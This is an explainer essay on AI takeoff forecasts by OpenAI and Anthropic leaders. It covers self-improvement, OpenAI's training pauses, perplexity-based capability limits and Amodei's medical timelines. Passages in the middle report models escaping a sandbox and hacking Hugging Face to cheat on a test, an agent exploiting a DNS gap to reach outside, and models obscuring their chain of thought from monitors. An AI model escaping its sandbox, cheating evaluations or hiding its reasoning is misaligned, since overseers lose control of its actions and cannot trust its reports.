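If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. When one step takes ten times the resources, two take a hundred times. An AI trying to improve itself would soon need more chips than exist. This is a better argument for a slow takeoff than anything in the 2023 footnote, though Altman didn't use it as one. Its weakness is that costs are falling as researchers find ways to get the same intelligence from fewer resources, and AI that joined the research could make them fall faster.

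But if Altman's claim about value is right, intelligence could climb at a steady pace while its effects on the economy accelerated sharply. He cited prices to show that costs were falling, but gave no figures for the claim about value. He added that "the world will not change all at once; it never does", meaning that people would spend their time in 2025 much as they had in 2024.

### "Continuous" is not "slow"

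OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) describes a change in the company's view of AGI. OpenAI used to expect a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, the only way to prepare would be to practise for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and expected to learn from each how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

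The change predated the announcement, since Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in 2023. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also complained that the new post tilted OpenAI towards releasing its models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who expects the next system to be only a little stronger than the last can reasonably put the burden of proof on the people who want to delay it, but doing so is reckless if progress can jump.

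An author at MIRI, a research institute that wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, replied in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025). The author points out that forecasters use "continuous" for progress that follows the existing trend, which can be extremely fast, and accuses OpenAI of "doublespeak" for promising a gradual transition that would also remake the world in a few years. The timing in that accusation is a little unfair, because OpenAI said only that the transformation would start within a few years. It did predict that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s.

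The main objection still holds, however. Learning from each system takes time, so the argument for safety depends on how many months pass before the next system and how much stronger that system is. OpenAI gave no figure for either. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz also disputed that progress is continuous, writing that the company's assumptions were far too strong and that AI had already passed several discontinuous points.

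### "The Gentle Singularity"

Three months later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. As evidence, he said that existing systems were already smarter than people in many ways and greatly increased their users' output. He was either using "takeoff" loosely or claiming that AI had more or less reached human level. He also gave milestones for each year through 2027, but his argument does not depend on them.

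Takeoff speed depends on feedback loops, above all the use of AI to do AI research. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. Fortune (2025) noted that researchers elsewhere were already working on AI that could improve itself. Altman reported that scientists said they were two or three times more productive than before AI, and wrote that if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

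A decade in a year is a tenfold speed-up, and a decade in a month is 120-fold. At the rate the scientists reported, a decade of research would still take three to five years, even if their impressions were accurate and applied to every part of the work. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did everything else instantly, a tenfold speed-up would require the work AI could not speed up, such as waiting for large training runs, to take no more than a tenth of the original time. A 120-fold speed-up would require it to take less than 1%. Altman introduced both figures with an "if" and gave no reason to think that either was close.

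The other loops are physical. Money earned from AI pays for more data centres, which support better AI, which earns more money. Altman also imagined companies making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots would mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that made more robots, chip plants and data centres. If their number could double every year, a million robots would become a billion in ten years, which would be very fast but still steady exponential growth.

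In 2023 Altman argued that a shortage of computing power would keep the takeoff slow. Two years later he was looking forward to robots that would automate data-centre construction and push the cost of intelligence down towards the cost of electricity. If they succeeded, they would remove the shortage on which his earlier safety argument depended.

Altman thought the change would feel gradual because people get used to almost anything. They are amazed when AI writes a good paragraph, but soon ask when it will write a good novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described progress as an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and asked readers to consider how a description of 2025 would have sounded in 2020.

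Altman was right about the curve, but every exponential looks like that from every point on it, whether it doubles each decade or each week, so its smoothness doesn't show how fast it is. He expected very fast change. He suggested that the world might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next, and he said that whole classes of jobs would disappear. "Gentle" therefore describes how people would experience the singularity, which is a prediction about human psychology more than about technology.

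The evidence for that prediction is thin. People did adjust quickly to ChatGPT, but it had not yet taken most of their jobs. Altman's other example, the change in work after the industrial revolution, took generations. People might also feel calm without being safe. In 2023 Altman had wanted a slow takeoff so that researchers and governments would have time to act. If a decade of research came to fit into one year, a government that took two years to pass a law would be regulating a technology that had advanced by 20 years' worth of research since it started. Altman still wanted to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence before spreading it widely, but he no longer explained how there would be enough time to do so. By 2026 he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, and found the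 prospect "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

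## How did OpenAI's leaders come to expect a faster takeoff and ask for limits?

Altman made his remark about a faster takeoff on 20 February 2026, at a public conversation in New Delhi during the week of India's AI summit. The previous autumn, OpenAI had set itself deadlines of September 2026 for an AI research "intern" and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. According to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026), Altman also said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and renewed his call for an international body to monitor advanced AI, like the one for nuclear energy. As reported, he didn't say how long he had expected takeoff to last or how long he now expected, so nobody can check the revision against events.

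### From "in the takeoff" to "in the singularity"

On 29 April, at a conference run by the payments company Stripe, chief executive Patrick Collison told Altman that the hosts had "arbitrarily decided" that the singularity began on 1 January, which made this day 119. Altman replied, "It does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff", and said he wouldn't dispute the date (*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, 2026). He explained that models had become much better around the turn of the year, especially at writing code, and that every week now felt a little different from the last.

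Altman was going along with a joke, so the exchange is weak evidence of a considered forecast. OpenAI had wondered why several developers crossed the same threshold at about the same time, and Altman attributed this to better reasoning, more data, feedback from programmers and the encouragement of knowing it was possible. If rivals tend to cross thresholds together, no single lab gets the runaway lead that OpenAI's founders feared in 2017.

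Three months later Altman went further, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast Relentless, in an episode released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as expecting it to be "hugely positive" and calling some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying". Days before the episode, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The models were looking for material to help them cheat on the test.

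In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that escaping human control was only part of the singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

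That is a good answer to anyone who takes the hack as proof, but neither news report quotes Altman doing so. The two men also defined the singularity differently. If it is the point at which change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict, the AI needs no goals of its own. Altman's claim is hard to accept even by that definition, because he had said in April that OpenAI had a clear idea of its products for the next two years. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, Altman expects the transformation to begin while daily life still seems normal, so he could count any new AI ability as a sign that it has arrived.

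### What Pachocki expects

Six weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist gave a much more careful account in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He recalled a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before answering. They stayed at the office, trying to grasp that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

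He now strongly expected, "based on internal results", that the speed of progress since then "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". If development continued on its current path, systems in the next few years would probably bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones and would increasingly drive their own development.

In the essay, Pachocki predicts that fast progress will continue, but not that the pace will keep increasing once AI takes over the research, as an intelligence explosion would require. Readers tended to describe the forecast as more definite than it was. In *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, Mowshowitz writes that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) "in a few years", but the essay uses that period for AI doing a growing share of the work and gives no date for full RSI.

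Pachocki thinks computing power drives most progress over periods of several years, and that researchers largely discover new algorithms when they have big enough computers to experiment on. He sees automated research as "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", in which AI will also improve the hardware it runs on. If he is right, RSI continues the existing trend, and the supply of chips still limits how fast a takeoff can go.

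He wrote that greatly accelerating AI research was not the right thing for the field to do collectively, especially in the short term. He said OpenAI was working towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

### Why he thinks full speed can't last

Pachocki described AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and they cannot fully describe how the resulting system works as a whole. They therefore can't determine its values by looking at a design. They have to train it to behave well and then find out whether it still does in situations the training never covered.

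He saw weaknesses in both of the main ways to train it into a model. Developers can reward good behaviour directly, which works well on average but depends on which situations they thought to include. During the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits on what they were supposed to do. Developers can also build on the decent characters that a model learns from its training text. But if they then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

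To check its models, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company tries not to reward or punish anything in that text, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and the newest can do a lot without writing out any reasoning.

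From this he concluded that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He thought the technology itself could keep advancing at the same speed, but that developers could not justify this indefinitely. His wording allowed some further scaling at maximum speed, and he considered OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared a set of safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies would then enforce.

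On the same day, OpenAI published a companion post about how much of its research AI agents were already doing. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI admitted in the post that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

### Defence as a reason to hurry

Pachocki also said that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. Some agents will act for criminals and some will pursue aims of their own, perhaps by bribing or blackmailing people. Defenders will need strong AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new protections. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

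Kahn called the argument circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷"AI刹车论"吓住* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title roughly means "We Can't Let Silicon Valley's Talk of AI Brakes Scare Us," goes further. It argues that if a lab says both that it must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen. The essay isn't neutral, since it also holds that a country that is behind and slows down never catches up.

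The two halves can be reconciled. Defenders need to be stronger than attackers, so if every lab slowed down, defenders could manage with weaker models. The argument then counts against one lab slowing down alone and in favour of all of them doing it together, which is roughly what Pachocki asked for. Some of the defensive work doesn't need new models, and he wrote of a narrow window for securing critical systems with the best models already available.

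A harder problem is that his argument requires AI that is both powerful and aligned, and he had just explained why developers are losing the ability to tell whether it is aligned. He proposed building an automated AI researcher to work on alignment with people still involved. OpenAI had announced much the same plan in July 2023, when it still trusted the chain of thought.

### The September pause

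On 12 September Altman backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down, and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He added that pacing does not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*), though OpenAI did stop two weeks later, at least for a while.

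The trigger was fairly minor. On 20 September an agent doing a search task found a gap in its sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, says OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September the company paused the training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any runs in which they used tools. It abandoned the training run concerned and planned a new one with more alignment work. The old run had already penalised such escapes, which fits Pachocki's point about rewards.

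OpenAI had already halted training once that summer, after the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Around the same time, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

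OpenAI stopped training in the middle of a race, while Scott Alexander's oil company only promised to stop later, so the pause is better evidence of sincerity than any essay. It is less clear how much the pause slowed progress. ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout, and by 18 November OpenAI was offering a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though it may have trained much of that model before the pause. OpenAI was also reacting to an accident, and a lab that pauses only after accidents is relying on the early ones being small.

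### A number for the pace

Any agreement to limit AI needs a way to measure it. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that all developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, which are standard, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%.

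Pachocki released some of OpenAI's internal scores. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) list them. The last column converts the scores into probabilities.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
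| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The gap between the mathematics model and the next range is 0.06 to 0.08, no larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's scores showed a steep acceleration in 2026, though this is only one year of one company's private data. He added that an "avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was conceivable as soon as 2027. This goes beyond his September essay, in which he wrote only of sustaining the current speed.

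OpenAI computes its perplexity scores on its own internal source code, so other labs can't reproduce them. A shared limit would need a text that all the labs could use. Writing out a chain of thought also doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss improvements in reasoning, the advance that kept Pachocki at the office in 2023.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure of intelligence among several. He thanked OpenAI for publishing the scores despite the real disadvantage to itself. Pachocki had acknowledged that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

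### A ceiling on superintelligence

Eight days later Altman and Brockman turned the idea of a limit into policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but sets out two principles:

1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They can rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.
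2. Before a lab passes each capability threshold, it should have to show that it has adequate safeguards.

The first principle would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because Altman and Brockman thought people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and they asked every leading lab to say the same.

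They backed perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but didn't say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Perplexity also fits the first principle badly, because a score of 0.70 can show that one model predicts text better than another but not how far either is ahead of people.

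They did indicate that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had reported in September that this ability was already declining, so a limit based on it might apply quite soon. But without a specific number or anyone to enforce the limit, each lab would decide for itself when it had reached it.

Altman runs one of the largest labs, so Landymore (2026) joked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that someone ought to do something about the problem. OpenAI answered that a careful lab acting alone falls behind, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

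### What had changed since 2023

OpenAI's leaders changed their forecast less than the headlines suggest. In 2023, Altman already expected that the final stages would probably go fast, and by 2026 he and Pachocki thought those stages were close. OpenAI had hoped for short timelines and a slow takeoff, but by its leaders' own account it was getting only the short timelines. This counts against the argument that starting early would slow the takeoff, although starting later might have led to an even faster one.

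Part of the new policy dated from 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested a joint slowdown and a yearly cap on capability growth. But at that time they wanted special oversight only for extraordinarily powerful systems, and warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. By late 2026 OpenAI had twice stopped training without waiting for anyone else, and it wanted standards that could soon affect its next models.

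The kind of limit was also new. A yearly cap limits the speed of a takeoff, but a ceiling limits only how far it goes, so labs could race up to it as fast as they liked. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) saw the same contrast between OpenAI's post and one Amodei published that day, which was mainly about speed. Under a ceiling, as under a yearly cap, a compute overhang could build up and capability could jump as soon as the limit rises. Altman had once worried about this, but in April he had said that demand for cheap intelligence was "effectively uncapped" and defended an enormous expansion of computing power.

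### "On the eve of the singularity"

Altman added limits on speed to the proposal in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December. He said he was not highly confident that the world could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong for people, so there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted all labs to share these limits and that he called this a regretful conclusion for a natural-born tech accelerationist.

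He also said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said it had already arrived. The two statements can't both be true of the same event. He may have meant the general rush of progress in July and full RSI in December, but he didn't say so. Together with his claim in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, they suggest that Altman uses "singularity" and "takeoff" to describe a mood more than a stage anyone could date. His policy statements and Pachocki's forecasts are more specific.

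In the interview, Altman was just as vague about what comes next. He expected that the coming models, with enough computing power and some kind of feedback loop, would invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps space elevators or nanobots. But he found it hard to say how quickly, and he would not make a confident prediction even about 2029, Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Sanders added that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because computing power, energy and the complexity of the real world limit it.

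Altman did not think the ceiling had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". He did not estimate how quickly that would happen. If people take decades to become much smarter, the ceiling would hold AI back for that long, unless better safety methods let labs raise it sooner.

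## What does Dario Amodei mean by a "compressed 21st century"?

Altman found it hard to say how quickly superhuman AI would produce new inventions, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a numerical forecast two years earlier. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The forecast is about the speed of science once a certain kind of AI exists. It implies little about how fast AI itself will improve, and Amodei was less confident about the economy.

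### A country of geniuses

Amodei starts the clock at "powerful AI", a term he prefers because he thinks "AGI" is imprecise and carries too much science-fiction baggage. He defines it by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet, so it can order materials and direct experiments.
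- It works alone for hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together as a team.

Amodei summarized this kind of AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies would do between 10 million and 100 million years' worth of human thinking every year. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and rejected the idea, which he associated with the word "singularity", that the AI could do centuries of scientific work almost at once. He argued that someone would still have to build hardware and run experiments.

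He also rejected the opposite view, that data and social factors already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He said the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias had raised this view as a serious concern, though he doubted that either fully believed it. He first answered that he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make drastically faster progress, then made a more detailed case for biology.

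### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal return" to mean the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task requires, and he listed five things that could slow progress on it.

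| Limit | Why more intelligence may not help | Amodei's example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results | A cancer cure may have a minimum development time |
| Need for data | Cleverness cannot replace missing observations | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them |
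| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially | Even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three orbiting bodies only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments change slowly | Regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
| Physical laws | Nothing can break them | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy |

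Amodei thought physical laws were the only absolute limits on AI. Given time, AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, help build a bigger particle accelerator or improve how trials work. He therefore expected the other limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less as the years passed. A tenfold speed-up averaged over a decade could start with several much slower years.

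The human constraints apply only to an AI that respects them. Amodei assumed an AI that would not break laws or hurt people to get results faster, and he set other kinds aside as a separate topic. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval to attack computer networks with AI, so some harms could arrive much sooner than the cures.

In a footnote, Amodei applied the same reasoning to Good's loop. He thought powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. On this view, AI could keep getting smarter quickly while other inputs set the pace of science, so an intelligence explosion would not by itself make medicine advance equally fast.

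### Where the factor of ten comes from

Fifty years of progress in 5 years is a tenfold speed-up, and so is a hundred years in 10. The AI's thinking speed doesn't enter into the calculation. Amodei based the factor on the history of biology, in three steps:

1. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR.
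2. With many more talented and creative researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.
3. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

He gave several reasons for the second step. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often scrappy ones that nobody had thought promising, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

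CRISPR is a good example of an overlooked clue, but Amodei chose it knowing that it had led to gene editing. Biologists have also overlooked many clues that would have led nowhere, and it takes experiments to tell them from the useful ones. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and more funding, so repeated success is not purely a sign of skill.

The third step matters just as much. If the big discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while routine work accounts for the other half and continues at its old pace, the overall speed-up is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. A decade then brings 55 years of progress instead of 100. Reaching the full factor of ten requires the routine work to speed up too.

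The speed-up Amodei describes comes largely from running many more projects at once, and from AI choosing better experiments and inventing better methods. Faster thinking alone wouldn't be enough. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks 100 times faster makes the project less than twice as fast.

In explaining why the factor isn't 100, Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would mean a speed-up of 100 or more, but a single year leaves less time for experiments that must follow one another. If a cure takes four rounds of experiments lasting a year each, it takes four years whether AI is working on ten other cures or ten thousand. Amodei was more confident that progress would take a minimum amount of time than that its rate had an upper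 limit.

He said a compressed century might bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, the earliest date he considered, all of this would happen between 2031 and 2036.

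### Clinical trials

Before a new medicine is sold, researchers must test it on people, usually in three phases with more patients in each. Amodei agreed that these trials limit how fast medicine can advance. He blamed bureaucracy for part of the delay but thought much of it came from the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large study to tell whether it is worth taking.

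His point is statistically sound. Other things being equal, the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also have a faster track for very effective drugs. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, though Amodei thought two months should have been enough. He reasoned that if a drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could work on many drugs at once and make several attempts within 5 to 10 years.

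But a vaccine tested during a pandemic is about the most favourable example available. Infections were common, so the trials soon showed a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Even if a drug prevented Alzheimer's perfectly, researchers would have to wait years for the untreated group to fall ill. Amodei acknowledged this problem for ageing, writing that AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone yet knowing it.

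He hoped that researchers could get round this with better animal and cell models, or with biomarkers, which are measurements that predict a later outcome. That could save a great deal of time, but researchers would first have to show that the biomarker predicts the outcome, which can itself take years for slow diseases.

### What "The Adolescence of Technology" changed

Amodei's second long essay on the subject, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It is mainly about dangers. Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI and asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. In this scenario the geniuses are ten times as fast as everyone else, although he also wrote that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people. He again expected a century of progress in a decade, this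 time including economic progress.

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI became about a year later. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, and fifteen months later he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, which means 2027 or 2028. Yet he had become more confident that it was near. He had mostly set timing aside in the first essay, but he now saw a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few.

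The bigger change was in his discussion of AI improving AI, which moved from a footnote to the opening pages. AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and, he said, already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He thought this loop might be only one to two years from full RSI, where one generation of AI builds the next on its own. In the footnote he had stressed how little such a loop would do for the rest of science, but now he stressed how quickly it was gaining speed.

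Amodei still described steady progress rather than a sudden jump. He said public opinion swung every few months between the belief that AI had hit a wall and excitement about some breakthrough that would change everything, while AI's abilities showed "a smooth, unyielding increase". Three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to it. If this exponential trend continued, which he called uncertain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

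But then he wrote that the exponential "probably underestimates" the likely rate, because of the feedback loop. The growth rate itself would then rise over time, unlike in a steady exponential. The two forecasts are alike only in that neither has a single moment when everything changes. Amodei did not estimate how much faster AI would improve once it was building its own successors, though the length of a takeoff depends heavily on that number.

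Amodei now expected AI to improve faster, but he still expected the compressed century to take about a decade. This is consistent with his earlier reasoning, because if experiments and trials limit the speed of progress, smarter AI saves little extra time. It also means a longer delay between AI becoming capable and the world changing. Amodei wrote that AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years, while many of the social consequences, including the job losses he forecast, could take a few years longer.

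Amodei talked to many companies and accepted the objection that adopting AI would take years in some places. But he argued that slow adoption would "merely buy us time", and probably less than people expected, because start-ups would help older firms adopt AI or replace them. That is plausible for software or accounting. The argument is weaker for medicine, the subject of his original forecast, because a start-up with a new drug faces the same clinical trials as an established firm.

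Amodei also made his earlier economic forecast sound bolder than it was. In the first essay, 20% annual growth was a "dream scenario" for developing countries, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. In the second, he recalled having suggested that economies might grow by 10–20% a year, applying the range to growth in general and leaving out the word "dream". An economy growing by 20% a year doubles in 3.8 years, just fast enough for the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. At 10% it takes 7.3 years, which is too slow.

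### Moving the start of the clock

Amodei repeated his forecast about disease several times in 2026, and its conditions became harder to find. The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reports an August post in which he again gave a timeline of 5 to 10 years. In September, Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026). Amodei responded that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years sounded hard but was possible if AI took part in every stage of biomedical research, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内"治愈大多数疾病"* (2026).

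In November he went a little further in a video for prospective investors in Anthropic's initial public offering. He said that in less than 10 years AI could stop cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness from being major unsolved problems. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that his 2024 timetable began only when powerful AI arrived and set a different goal for each disease.

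The new deadline is the end of 2036, which is also when the period he gave in 2024 would end, assuming powerful AI arrived in 2026. By January 2026, however, he put the earliest arrival at 2027 or 2028. Adding 5 to 10 years gives 2032 to 2038, so "less than 10 years" fits only part of his range, unless he thinks powerful AI has already arrived.

A post with 2.45 million views gave an even stronger version, saying Amodei predicted that all four would be "cured". Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, reproduced the post and compared Amodei's claims to those of Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected that cancer is more than one disease and that eradicating it will take more than a decade. He called the timetable for mental illness "absolute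 fantasy".

Amodei had made a similar point about cancer in 2024, writing that it was extremely varied and that some rare forms might well persist. He had promised only better treatment for heart disease. Critics of the short version were therefore attacking a claim that his essay does not make, but Amodei himself had left out much of the essay's caution. He had also explained in 2024 that Anthropic said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

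### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Drug executives and medical experts mostly object that AI cannot get around trials and approvals, as Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. MIT Technology Review noted that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and concluded that curing humanity's diseases within a decade was impossible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

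"Impossible" is slightly too strong, because a drug that entered trials by late 2029 could finish by late 2036. But that would leave researchers three years to find the cures, with no time for a second attempt. Amodei's plan needs several attempts, so testing would have to take about one year instead of seven. In 2024, his main evidence that testing could be this fast was the COVID vaccines.

AI's record in drug development so far gives little support to Amodei's prediction. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at proposing drugs, but those drugs get stuck in Phase II trials, where many other drugs also fail. In Phase II, researchers first have to show that a drug works in a substantial number of patients. Venture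 capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

This is the best evidence for the view Amodei attributed to Cowen and Yglesias. If intelligence were the scarce input, having many more promising candidates should have led to more working medicines. The scarce input seems to be knowledge of how the human body will respond. The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe thinks much of the existing cell data is too messy to use. "We don't know how to clean this stuff up", he wrote, adding that it may not be possible.

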